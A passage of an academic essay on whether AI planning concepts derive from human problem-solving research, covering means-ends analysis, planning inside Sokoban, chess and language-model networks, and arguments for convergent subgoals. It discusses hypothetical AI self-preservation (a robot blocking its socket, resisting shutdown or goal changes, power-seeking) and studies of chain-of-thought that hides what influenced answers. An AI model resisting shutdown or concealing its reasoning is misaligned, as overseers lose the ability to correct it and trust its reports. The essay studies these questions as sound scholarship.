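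Still, whether a fact is a landmark depends on how somebody has described the problem. If the list of actions leaves out a window between the rooms, a fact can count as a landmark even though it isn't necessary in the actual building. Newell and Simon's distinction between the task environment and the solver's representation of it applies here too. A person who describes a problem for a planner may overlook options that a different kind of solver would notice.

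Landmarks are also hard to find. Hoffmann and colleagues proved that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, so it is generally as hard as deciding whether a problem has any plan. Their program therefore finds only some of the landmarks and uses them to split a problem into smaller ones. In tests on eight kinds of problem, splitting problems this way made two versions of FF, a leading planner, consistently faster and another planner faster on about half of them, though the plans were usually slightly longer. Lecturers at the University of Basel now teach landmarks as a source of heuristic estimates.

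A planner that looks for landmarks in this way turns them into subgoals, but a solver can pass through a landmark without pursuing it. If Shakey had wandered at random, going through doors and pushing whatever was there until a box happened to end up in room 1, it would have been in room 2 on the way without having any subgoals.

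## Whether people solve problems by means-ends analysis

People, like the wandering robot, can solve a problem without setting any subgoals. So premise 2 of the inheritance argument, that the ideas AI researchers took from people describe human thinking in particular, could be false. People may seldom use means-ends analysis, in which case Newell and Simon gave AI an idealization. Or they may use it only where any other solver would, in which case it fits people but isn't specific to them.

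### Crossing the river

GPS could solve the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, so psychologists could compare how it and people did so. The usual version has three missionaries and three cannibals (hobbits and orcs in some experiments) and a boat that holds two, and the shortest solution takes eleven crossings. After five crossings, two missionaries and two cannibals are on the far bank, and the only way forward is to bring one of each back. Anyone who measures progress by the number of people across will resist this move, because it reduces that number from four to two. Ohlsson thinks misjudgements of this kind explain why even very smart people can be stuck for minutes.

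People seem to reduce differences, but it is harder to show that they set subgoals. In 1974 the psychologist James Greeno compared people's solutions with those of GPS. According to Ohlsson, Greeno found that people put together short runs of correct forward moves rather than working through a stack of subgoals.

*Modeling strategy shifts in a problem-solving task* (Simon and Reed, 1976) fitted a simulation to people's moves in a harder version of the missionaries-and-cannibals problem, with five of each and a boat that holds three. In the model, people begin by trying to keep the two groups equal on each bank, and later switch to getting as many people across as they can. Participants who were given a hint that at one point three cannibals would be on the far bank without the boat took about 20 moves on average, compared with about 30 for those without it. The experimenters had supplied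 a subgoal, which would hardly have helped so much if people had already been setting good subgoals themselves.

In another experiment with the harder version, people seemed not to look ahead by even one move. Schmalhofer and Polson (1986), in *A production system model for human problem solving*, divided 120 students into three groups. Two groups saw the current position and a list of possible moves with their results, while the third saw only the current position. The list should have saved work for anyone who normally calculates a move's result before making it. But all three groups averaged 27 or 28 legal moves, chose them equally fast, and made several illegal moves. Schmalhofer and Polson concluded that people hadn't been calculating results at all. The illegal moves would be hard to explain if the calculation were simply so easy that the list saved little effort.

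Jeffries, Polson and colleagues (1977), in *A process model for Missionaries-Cannibals and other river-crossing problems*, compared four versions of the puzzle that had the same rules but different stories. People made about the same number of legal moves in each version but very different numbers of illegal ones. A model that combined means-ends heuristics with assumptions about memory and about noticing illegal moves accounted for all four versions. According to Schmalhofer and Polson, though, the model couldn't account for the harder puzzle without elaborate additions made for that purpose.

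The legal moves may have varied so little because the puzzle leaves little choice. Knowles and Delaney (2005), in *Lasting Reductions in Illegal Moves Following an Increase in Their Cost*, point out that the states of the standard version lie almost in a straight line, so at nearly every point the solver can only go forward or back. They gave the puzzle to 70 students, 64 of whom solved it within the 20 minutes allowed. Some of the students had to rate ten words for pleasantness after an illegal move before they could continue. This penalty reduced illegal moves but had no effect on legal ones. Anyone who finishes the puzzle has to follow more or less the same line, so a program can make the same moves as a person even if it chooses them by a different process.

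Anderson argues that the subgoals are missing because the river puzzle has few preconditions that a solver must work to meet, so the method has little to turn into subgoals. People may therefore be using the full method even though only difference reduction shows. Anderson adds that people show only the subgoals in other tasks, because those tasks offer no useful measure of similarity to the goal. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since a person who shows either half of the method counts as having both. A proper test needs a task that calls for both halves.

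### Subgoals in the Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi, small disks block large ones, so solvers have plenty of reason to set subgoals. Anderson quotes a person who says that disk 4 has to go to the third peg, but disk 3 is in the way, so disk 3 must go to the second peg, but disk 1 is in the way there. GPS could have produced the same chain of subgoals. Anderson and a colleague also found that the time people took to make a move was strongly correlated with the number of subgoals they had to set before it. These timings don't depend on the reliability of what people say about their thinking.

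But people may not begin with means-ends analysis. In 1979 Yuichiro Anzai and Simon studied one person's transcript from four attempts at the five-disk puzzle. The shortest solution takes 31 moves. According to lecture notes by Sharon Goldwater, the person showed little sign of a strategy at first and followed simple constraints, such as not going back and not moving the same disk twice in a row. In later attempts the person set subgoals, first for single disks and then for whole stacks. This is a single case, but it shows a person acquiring the method during the experiment.

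Anderson believes that means-ends analysis is innate, which seems to conflict with this. Both can be true if people have the method from the start but can't use it until they see the problem in the right way. The subject had to realize that the largest disk out of place was the most important difference, whereas the programmers had given GPS that information. Anderson cites similar work on children by the psychologist David Klahr, who argued that they are capable of means-ends analysis but often represent problems too poorly for it to help. Klahr (1984) later gave children aged four to six puzzles in which the right order of the subgoals was unclear. They behaved as if they were trying out moves and looking two steps ahead for the goal, with some sense of whether they were getting closer. So children who can use means-ends analysis may still use something simpler when a puzzle doesn't make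 the subgoals obvious.

Even a perfect solution doesn't reveal how the solver found it, because different strategies might produce the same moves. In 1975 Simon identified four kinds of strategy for the Tower of Hanoi. In one, the solver breaks the problem into subgoals. In two others, the solver responds to what they see on the pegs, and in the fourth, the solver memorizes the moves. The strategies differ in how much the solver must remember and whether they still work with more disks.

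### Beginners and experts in physics

Suppose a car starts from rest and accelerates at 2 metres per second per second for 5 seconds, and students have to find how far it goes. One student might start from the distance, which is average speed times time. The average speed is unknown, so finding it becomes a subgoal. It is half the final speed, which is also unknown but can be found by multiplying acceleration by time, giving 10 metres per second. The average speed is therefore 5 metres per second and the distance is 25 metres. Another student might work forwards from the given numbers, finding the final speed, then the average, then the distance. Both students use the same three equations, but they think of them in opposite orders.

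In 1980 Jill Larkin, John McDermott, Dorothea Simon and Herbert Simon reported that beginners tend to work backwards, as in the first solution, and experts forwards, as in the second. They wrote two programs, one for each way of working, and compared the order in which each program applied the principles of physics with the order people used. The programs matched the two groups well. Anderson counts this research as support for means-ends analysis, but it supports the method only for beginners, because the experts weren't using it on these problems.

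VanLehn (1988), in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, describes the usual explanation, that expertise lets people replace search with recognition. An expert who has met many similar problems recognizes the type and remembers how to solve it. On this view, people use means-ends analysis when they don't yet know what to do. Newell held that people are always searching to some extent, and that the search becomes obvious when something unfamiliar happens in a familiar task. If so, experts should also work backwards when a problem is unfamiliar enough.

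The educational psychologist John Sweller found that means-ends analysis can prevent people from becoming experts. In the early 1980s, Sweller and colleagues gave students a starting number and a target, and allowed only two operations, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 69. To turn 31 into 3, for example, a student goes from 31 to 93, 24, 72 and 3. The solution to every problem was to alternate the two operations. The students solved the problems easily, but few of them noticed the rule. They could choose each step by comparing the current number with the target, so they didn't need to look for a pattern.

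Sweller explained this by the load on working memory. A person using means-ends analysis has to keep in mind the present state, the goal, the difference between them and any subgoals, which leaves little capacity for learning. In related experiments, students learned more when asked to work out whatever they could than when asked to find one particular quantity. These results are fairly good evidence that people use means-ends analysis when given a definite goal. They also point to a human limitation, because a program with enough memory could both compare each state with the goal and record the pattern of its steps.

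### Is there a general human method?

Ohlsson judges GPS a failure as a general theory of human thinking because people have no strategy that they apply to every kind of problem. Different people also use different strategies on the same problem. Given clues about the order of some coloured blocks, some people picture the whole stack and read off the answer, while others use the clues one at a time to eliminate wrong answers. *The Minimal Control Principle Predicts Strategy Shifts* notes that, to researchers who analyse protocols, every subject often seems to use a different strategy.

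Ohlsson also objects to GPS's table of differences and operators, which the researchers had to write anew for each kind of task. A psychologist can't say that people learned the table from experience if the theory is meant to explain how they solve unfamiliar problems. This is a problem for Simon's definition of means-ends analysis, in which the solver remembers which operators have reduced such differences before. Simon and Newell had already weakened their claim somewhat by 1971. They wrote that finding and reducing differences had been central to their theory for a decade, but that data from more tasks had shown it to be "a special case" of more general ways of using information to guide search.

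Ohlsson thinks heuristic search is the part of Newell and Simon's theory that survives. When a problem is unfamiliar, the solver is bound to make some wrong choices. After a bad result, the solver can only give up or try something else, so anyone who succeeds must try actions, judge the results and change course. Ohlsson says this holds for animals and machines as well as people, and calls heuristic search a necessary component of any system that can solve unfamiliar problems. That is a little too strong, because a solver could reach the goal by moving at random, without ever judging its progress. But few interesting problems can be solved that way in a reasonable time. If Ohlsson is right, the part of the theory that has lasted best isn't specific to humans.

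Anderson takes almost the opposite view, calling means-ends analysis the premier human problem-solving method and treating it as a general description of how human thinking is organized. In his view, even adding up a restaurant bill, which doesn't feel like solving a problem, has the same structure as a hard puzzle, with less search. He concedes that people sometimes rely on hill climbing instead.

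On how often people use the method, Ohlsson's examples seem to me[REMOVED]

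## Planning in neural networks, with and without human data

If a machine learns to plan without any examples of human problem-solving, planning can't be unique to people. GPS couldn't test this, because its programmers wrote the method into it. A *neural network* is a better subject because nobody has to write down a method for it. It is a large set of numbers that training adjusts until the network does well at a task. But nobody knows which method the network has learned, so researchers have to look for one inside it.

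### A network that pushes boxes

In Sokoban, a puzzle much like Shakey's tasks, the player moves around a small grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on Sokoban by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries out actions and training strengthens whatever leads to reward. The network was trained without human solutions and had no built-in search procedure or program for predicting the results of its moves. It solved 99% of the test levels. It solved more levels when it had to stand still for a few steps at the start, which may mean it used the extra steps to plan.

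A large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined the inside of a network of the same design. The paper counts an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. A person can meet this definition, but the agent does not have to be human.

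Bush and colleagues mainly used *probes*, simple classifiers that try to read some fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted where the agent would come from when it next stepped onto the square. Both did far better than probes that saw only the board, and their predictions, drawn on the board, mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The researchers also tested whether the network stores a list of its upcoming actions in order, but probes for such a list did only slightly better than probes that saw the board alone. The plan seems to be more like a map of directions across the board than a list of actions.

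The map changed as the network worked. In one level, the network first marked an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one that was open. In another, it changed which target a box was meant for. The plans became more accurate when the agent had to stand still.

A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the network's activity directly. They built levels with a long route and a short route, which the agent would normally take. Then they added the signal for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a signal for the right direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they altered, the agent walked the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts and pushed a box along it in 56% to 81%. Random signals of similar strength succeeded in 4% to 34%.

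Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another network of this design:

1. Paths begin as activity next to the boxes and the targets.
2. The network extends them a square at a time, forwards from each box and backwards from each target.
3. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and erases its last few steps, so that another route can take over.
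4. Where two routes leave a square in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Erasing the network's memory of these paths cut its success rate by 58%, while erasing the other parts of its memory cut it by about 10%. Taufeeque and colleagues also improved the network by hand. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but when they strengthened the extension step by a factor of 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level.

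The network searches backward from the target, much as Pappus's geometers worked back from the finished figure, and it searches forward at the same time.

Subgoals are harder to identify. A box has to pass through every square on its path, but the network extends many paths at once and has nothing like GPS's tree of goals. The best candidate comes from a simpler network that Bush and colleagues examined in an appendix. Probes for the boxes' movements improved until about the tenth layer, and probes for the agent's movements until about the sixteenth. Bush and colleagues suggest, on what they call preliminary evidence, that the network first plans where the boxes should go and then derives the agent's movements from that plan. Getting behind a box would then be a subgoal in the ordinary sense, since the agent has to be there before it can push the box.

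Neither study describes a network that ranks the differences between the board and the goal and picks an action to reduce the worst of them. This is the half of means-ends analysis that Newell and Simon probably did get from a protocol.

### What the designers built in

Guez and colleagues said that their network had no special structure beyond standard components, which is mostly fair. Networks with some form of planning built in did worse on the same levels, solving 84%, 57% and 56%.

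The network's standard components suit Sokoban unusually well. Its internal activity has the same grid layout as the board, which gives it somewhere to represent a plan. Each square is influenced mainly by its neighbours, which matches a game where everything moves one square at a time. The network also repeats its computation three times before each move, which gives it time to form a plan. Bush and colleagues acknowledge how well the design fits the game. Their simpler network still seemed to plan without repeated computation, but it also had a grid layout. Their results from a version of Pac-Man were much less clear.

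The designers also chose the rewards. In Bush and colleagues' version, the agent gained a point for each box it pushed onto a target, lost one for pushing a box off, and gained ten for finishing. The designers therefore supplied one level of subgoals, since putting a single box in place is a step towards solving the puzzle. They didn't supply a method for getting the box there, and the agent learned to search backward and erase bad routes without being given one. The puzzle supplied the states and operators, as the blackboard did for the engineering student, but a person playing Sokoban gets those too.

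Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network activity representing a path contains no measure of the path's length, even though training slightly penalized every step. The agent usually chooses short routes because their two ends meet sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this fact to make it choose the longer of two paths. Someone who only watched the agent play would probably have concluded that it had a goal of finding short routes, which its plans don't represent.

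### Looking ahead in chess

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without human games. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes how Thomas McGrath and colleagues used AlphaZero to check whether networks contain human concepts only because they learn from human data. They found that late in training, AlphaZero clearly represented the "bishop pair", the advantage of still having both bishops. A network can therefore develop a concept that people use without learning from them, presumably because the concept is useful in chess.

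Leela Chess Zero is an open project that follows the same approach. Its network normally guides a separate search program, but in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied how the network chooses a move without that program. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve but a weaker one couldn't.

In each puzzle, the researchers replaced the network's activity at one square with activity from a slightly altered position. The effect was unusually large at the square where the player's next move would land after the opponent's reply. The average change there was enough to cut the network's confidence in the right move from, say, 50% to 13%. The most influential unrelated square had less than a third of that effect. A probe could also predict with 92% accuracy where that later move would land, compared with 15% for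 a probe on an untrained network.

Jenner and colleagues looked at only one line of play and didn't claim that the network compares alternatives. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that it does. Disrupting the squares involved in one promising line often made the network switch to another. Cruz also found faint traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) concluded that a newer Leela network considers its candidate moves largely in parallel, which a person can't do.

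None of these studies reports subgoals or a search backwards from checkmate. Leela passes information about a later move back to the square of an earlier one, but this is a way of using moves it has already predicted. A Sokoban player knows where the boxes must end up, whereas a chess player would have to work back from an enormous number of possible checkmates.

Leela is also a weaker test of premise 2 than the Sokoban agent, because its designers built in more. According to Jenner and colleagues, the network's input includes which squares a piece could reach from each square in one move. More importantly, the released network learned to imitate statistics that a tree-search program had recorded during games of self-play, as *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) explains. Leela therefore had no human examples, but it had many examples of the output of a search method that people had designed.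 The look-ahead is still a real finding, because Leela might have matched those examples by recognizing patterns, but it doesn't show planning emerging without a search to imitate.

Finding a plan inside a network doesn't guarantee that the network will follow it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers had the right move but its final output didn't. The look-ahead was working normally, but the later layers replaced the right move, usually swapping a sacrifice for a quiet, safe-looking move. When Sandmann and colleagues made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of these puzzles. This matters for Goal Pursuit, Thorstad's claim about what agents would be likely to do, because a system may compute that an action would help and still not take it.

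### Rhymes and the word "an"

A *language model* is a network that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people. Developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. It produces its output one piece at a time, which might suggest that it does not plan how a sentence will end.

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, published a study of what happens inside Claude when it writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reported that Claude was already representing possible rhymes internally at the line break, and that it wrote the second line to end in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the idea of "rabbit", Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted the idea of "green", it wrote a sensible line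 that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

One of the researchers gave a smaller example in a comment on the LessWrong post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*. Asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To produce "an" rather than "a", it has to settle on "astronomer" first and work backwards. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) replicated the rhyme finding in models that anyone can download, and cites work by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, who argue that such planning emerges as models get larger.

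Claude's habit of choosing a rhyme early may not come from poets, since a finished poem doesn't record the order in which the poet thought of the words. Claude has presumably read advice on writing verse, which may have helped, but a simpler explanation is that choosing the rhyme early makes the rest of the line easier to predict. Training would favour the habit for that reason even if no poet had ever worked that way, so a model that learns from human writing isn't always learning a human method.

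### The Tower of Hanoi again

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested "reasoning models" on the Tower of Hanoi, a river-crossing puzzle and two others. Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. They did well on the Tower of Hanoi with a few disks, but their accuracy had fallen to about zero by ten disks, which take 1,023 moves. Giving them the solution method didn't help much. Near the point of failure, they also began to write less working.

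Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with a Claude model as co-author. The Apple team had required models to list every move, and Lawsen argued that the longest lists ran into the models' output limits. When asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, models could handle fifteen disks. Some of the river-crossing puzzles, those with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three, have no solution.

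Lawsen's point about the river crossings is decisive, but the length limit probably doesn't explain every failure on the Tower of Hanoi. The dispute was only partly about planning. Once a solver sees that the largest disk must move first and the smaller ones are in the way, little planning is left. The remaining difficulty is writing down a thousand moves without a slip, which few people would manage either. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues showed that this kind of execution can be separated from planning. They had a language model solve the puzzle with twenty disks, over a million moves, without an error. They asked the model for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among several calls. The researchers had supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out.

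For finding plans, the comparison with specialized planning programs is more informative, and frontier models now rival those programs. In a 2025 evaluation, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp also replaced the meaningful names in the problems with arbitrary ones, much as Newell and Simon's experiment hid the meaning of its logic symbols. All the models did worse, so familiar words had been helping them to some extent. But the drop was smaller than earlier studies had found with older models, which suggests that the newer ones rely less on such cues.

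Newer training methods also rely less on examples. *CARL* (2026) found that language models improved more on planning problems when they trained by trial and reward than on correct answers, which often came without the reasoning behind them. A problem often has many good plans, and a model trained on one answer may memorize it. A current reasoning model therefore gets its language and a great deal of knowledge from people, but its skill at planning may come partly from the kind of training that produced the Sokoban agent.

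### Chains of reasoning as protocols

A reasoning model's written working closely resembles a think-aloud protocol. The model proposes a step, finds a problem, writes "wait" and goes back. These transcripts are available in almost unlimited supply and, unlike Newell and Simon's tape recordings, do not need to be typed up.

A model's written chain of thought only partly resembles the engineering student's protocol. The student's speech was a by-product of his thinking, and the lines on the blackboard kept track of where he was. The model's chain fills both roles, because the model uses what it has already written as input when it continues. The chain also partly reflects how people write. A model trained on many people's accounts of solving problems could write "wait" because it has found a mistake, or because such accounts tend to include the word.

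In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025), Priyanka Kargupta, Stella Li and colleagues compared more than 170,000 reasoning chains from language models with 54 human think-aloud transcripts. The people used more abstraction, while the models tended to list possibilities and work through them in order, especially on loosely defined problems. So even a model that has learned from human writing may not reason as people do.

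In the same year, Andrea de Varda and colleagues reported that the problems on which models wrote the longest chains of thought were also the ones that took people longest. This could mean that models and people solve problems alike, but Simon and Newell's remark about adaptive solvers applies here too, since a hard problem may demand more steps from any solver.

A model's chain of thought may not faithfully reflect the computation behind it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to questions. When a hint had evidently changed the answer, only 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought mentioned it, and 39% of DeepSeek R1's did. Similarly, most of Maier's subjects didn't mention the swinging cord.

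Anthropic's researchers also compared how Claude added 36 and 59 with how it said it had done so. Claude ran two processes in parallel, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain themselves in much the same way.

The case for trusting a model's chain of thought is stronger when the model can't solve the problem without it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that if a problem is too hard to solve in a single pass, the model has to write intermediate results into the text, which makes them difficult to hide. This resembles Ericsson and Simon's distinction between voicing a thought while using it and explaining it afterwards. On either account, a written plan that the model needs to finish a long task is fairly good evidence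 of planning, while a later explanation of why it did something is much weaker evidence.

### Inheritance through data

The inheritance argument concerns concepts that researchers took from people. A language model could also pick up human ways of choosing and pursuing goals directly from human text, independently of what Newell and Simon did. It learns from novels, diaries, court records and advice columns, in which people pursue goals, make plans and protect themselves. It could learn these ways even if every concept researchers use to describe it were neutral. Conversely, describing the Sokoban agent in words that go back to GPS doesn't make the agent any more human.

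The two routes therefore need different evidence. The evidence for concepts is in definitions and their history, while the evidence for data has to come from the model. The results so far are mixed. For example, the model's explanation of its addition came from people, but the method it used did not.

Self-preserving behaviour in a language model is hard to interpret. Suppose a model learns that someone is about to shut it down before it finishes a task, and it acts to prevent this. It may have worked out that it can't finish the task if it is switched off, which would be planning. It may also be continuing a familiar story, since its training text includes a lot of fiction about machines that resist being switched off, and even more about people who don't want to die. Both may be true, because a model playing a character might plan competently on that character's behalf. The model's written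 reasoning can't settle the matter alone, since a planner and an imitator would both write "I must stay on to finish the task".

Experiments could help distinguish planning from imitation. If the model is planning, its resistance to shutdown should disappear when shutdown would no longer affect the task or is itself the way to complete it. If it is imitating, its resistance should depend more on how closely the situation resembles the stories, and should be weaker in a model trained on text without them. If a network trained only on Sokoban learned to avoid a square that switched it off, imitation couldn't be the reason, because its training included no such stories.

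## What arguments for convergent subgoals assume about planning

In a ten-minute conference talk in 2008, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) argued that a chess-playing robot would try to stop people from unplugging it, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, unless its designers were very careful. A Sokoban network that learned to avoid a square that switched it off would behave much as he predicted. Premise 3 of the inheritance argument is that predictions like Omohundro's depend on the planning concepts that researchers took from records of human problem solving. Testing this premise requires identifying the sort of planner each argument needs.

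### The chess robot

Omohundro considers a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. Such a system could be a neural network, a theorem prover, a genetic algorithm or a production system. A production system consists of rules that each pair a condition with an action, like those Newell and Simon drew up from transcripts, but Omohundro treats it no differently from the others.

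The theory of action comes from economics. An agent's *expected utility* for an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

which means that the agent takes each possible outcome *o*, multiplies its probability given the action by how much the agent values it, and adds up the results. According to a theorem that goes back to John von Neumann's work in the 1940s, an agent that doesn't act as if it maximized this sum leaves itself open to exploitation. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles, spending time and energy without ever getting anywhere better. Markets and natural selection punish only the irrationalities that some competitor already exploits. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to look for every such weakness in itself and remove the ones that are cheap enough to fix, until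 it behaves much like the rational agent in an economics textbook.

Self-protection follows almost immediately. Suppose the robot values every game of chess equally and expects to play 1,000 more if it stays on. Someone is about to unplug it, and it estimates that blocking the socket has a 60% chance of working. Blocking is then worth 600 expected games, compared with none for doing nothing. To choose between them, the robot needs a model that predicts the effects of its actions and a way to compare the totals. It doesn't need to look for differences between the present state and the goal, or even to have "stay on" as a separate subgoal, though an observer would probably say it had one. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the argument to a form that his nine-year-old nephew could explain to friends.

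Bostrom is less sure about the pressure towards perfect rationality. An agent that never expects to meet a bookmaker who could exploit its inconsistent beliefs loses little by keeping them, and it saves the effort of correcting them. But a chess-playing robot can be far from perfectly rational and still work out that it needs electricity to play.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) raises a more basic objection, that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers gave it, so it makes no sense to expect the program to pursue that goal by other means. This is right about ordinary chess programs, because their only actions are chess moves and no series of chess moves blocks a socket. In Newell and Simon's terms, the socket is part of the program's task environment but not of its representation. Omohundro's robot has a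 model of the world that includes the socket and the robot itself. His argument therefore applies to planners with a broad enough model, but his claim about "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system" covers more than those planners.

### Bostrom's two cases

Bostrom credits Omohundro with the underlying idea but dislikes his word "drive", which suggests an urge that willpower might resist. For example, people file tax returns because it saves them trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Bostrom argues that some things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals, and are therefore "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

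One convergent subgoal is self-preservation, at least for an agent whose final goal lies some way in the future. People tend to value survival for its own sake, but Bostrom's argument doesn't require that an AI does.

Another convergent subgoal is what Bostrom calls goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's final goals unchanged. An agent will do more to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the chess robot resists an attempt to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. The argument covers only final goals, since any sensible agent changes its subgoals when it learns something new. Bostrom thinks goal-content integrity is in a sense more fundamental than survival for software that can copy itself, because a copy with the same goals can carry on the work. He also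 lists exceptions, such as an agent that might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an agent that lets someone rewrite its goals isn't necessarily making a mistake. That would undermine Bostrom's claim that agents have a reason to preserve their goals, but perhaps not the prediction that they will. A robot that chooses actions by forecasting how much chess will follow would still give a low score to letting someone rewrite its goals, whether or not rationality requires it to preserve them.

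Bostrom's claims up to this point are about probabilities, and the planner enters only with the phrase "likely to be pursued". He connects the two by claiming that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize its true instrumental reasons and act on them. This is close to true by definition, since by intelligence he means something like skill at means-ends reasoning. But he assumes very little about how the agent reasons, and he allows that a highly intelligent system might be so alien that it has nothing clearly corresponding to beliefs or desires. Neither of his cases involves finding a difference and choosing an operator to reduce it, so his phrase seems to resemble Newell and Simon's mostly in wording.

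### Fetching the coffee

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the argument for self-preservation its best-known form in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* quotes it: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This sounds like classical planning, because walking to the machine, filling the cup and carrying it back all share the precondition that the robot is working.

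A classical planner, though, would do nothing about this precondition. In classical planning only the planner changes the world, so a robot that works at the start goes on working unless it switches itself off. A partial-order planner would protect the condition only by never scheduling "switch off" before "deliver the coffee". The protection would lapse after the delivery, because no later step would need the robot to be working. To guard its off switch, the robot would need a model in which other people act and some actions that would stop them, both of which classical planning leaves out. A useful coffee robot would presumably have both, so Russell's point may well hold for real machines.

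### The trip to San Francisco

Joe Carlsmith describes his planner more fully than the others do. His paradigm for "agentic planning" is "a certain type of human cognition", such as planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree. In Carlsmith's account, the agent has a model of how its actions lead to outcomes, and it uses the model to select actions whose outcomes rate highly by its own criteria.

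Carlsmith doesn't require the agent to maximize expected utility. It needn't plan internally, as long as describing it as a planner is accurate enough to predict what it does. By this standard, DeepMind's MuZero, which learns a model of a game and plans with it, qualifies. A thermostat doesn't, and Carlsmith is unsure about AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft. His argument also requires *strategic awareness*, a model broad enough to predict such things as what would happen if the system tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo lacks this because its model covers only the Go board. The objection about chess programs therefore doesn't apply to Carlsmith's argument.

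The trip to San Francisco is a human example, but it doesn't support the inheritance argument, because it only illustrates the two-part description, and nothing in that description is specific to people. Bush and colleagues used a very similar definition when they looked for planning in a network that had never been trained on human solutions. Carlsmith is also wary of reasoning from people to machines. He says that claims that an AI will need whatever ability people use for a task have a "quite poor" track record. To the objection that people seek power only because of their evolutionary history, he replies that the argument starts from the usefulness of power, not from people.

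He does think the argument needs planners to be convincing. In a footnote he writes that it is "strongest when it leans on" an expectation that something like agentic planning will develop. Another footnote sketches a version without planning:

1. A system brings about some result X in a wide range of complex situations.
2. This behaviour should carry over to a new situation, C.
3. In C, gaining power would bring about X.
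4. So the system will probably gain power in C.

This argument involves no goals or plans, but it depends heavily on step 2, as Carlsmith points out. Suppose trainers rewarded the system for X only when it didn't visibly seek power. Both its success at X and its restraint might carry over to C, and we can't tell from the argument which would have the stronger effect. Step 2 is easier to defend if the system is assumed to be a planner, because a planner can work out from its model that power would help in a situation it has never met.

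### Four outcomes and a junction

A small graph shows how much of the thesis needs a planner. An office robot is running at closing time. It can let a guard switch it off, or it can keep running and then do one of three things overnight. There are four possible outcomes, each with a single path to it:

| Outcome | Path |
|---|---|
| The coffee is ready by morning | Closing time → still running → coffee |
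| The robot has played chess all night | Closing time → still running → chess |
| The robot has sorted the post | Closing time → still running → post |
| The robot is in storage | Closing time → storage |

The table shows that every path to three of the four outcomes passes through the junction "still running", which makes it a landmark for those three. This would be true even if the robot moved at random or had never been built. Goal Realization, the claim that certain things would help to achieve a wide range of goals, likewise depends only on facts about paths and doesn't require a planner.

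Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things, also depends on whether agents find useful junctions and act on them. Suppose the robot's goal is one of the four outcomes, chosen at random. If the robot tosses a coin at closing time, it passes through the junction half the time, whatever its goal. If it always goes with the guard, it never passes through. If it can trace the paths and acts on what it finds, it keeps running, and so passes through the junction, whenever its goal is coffee, chess or post, which is three times in four. The graph is the same in all three cases, so the difference comes from how the robot chooses.

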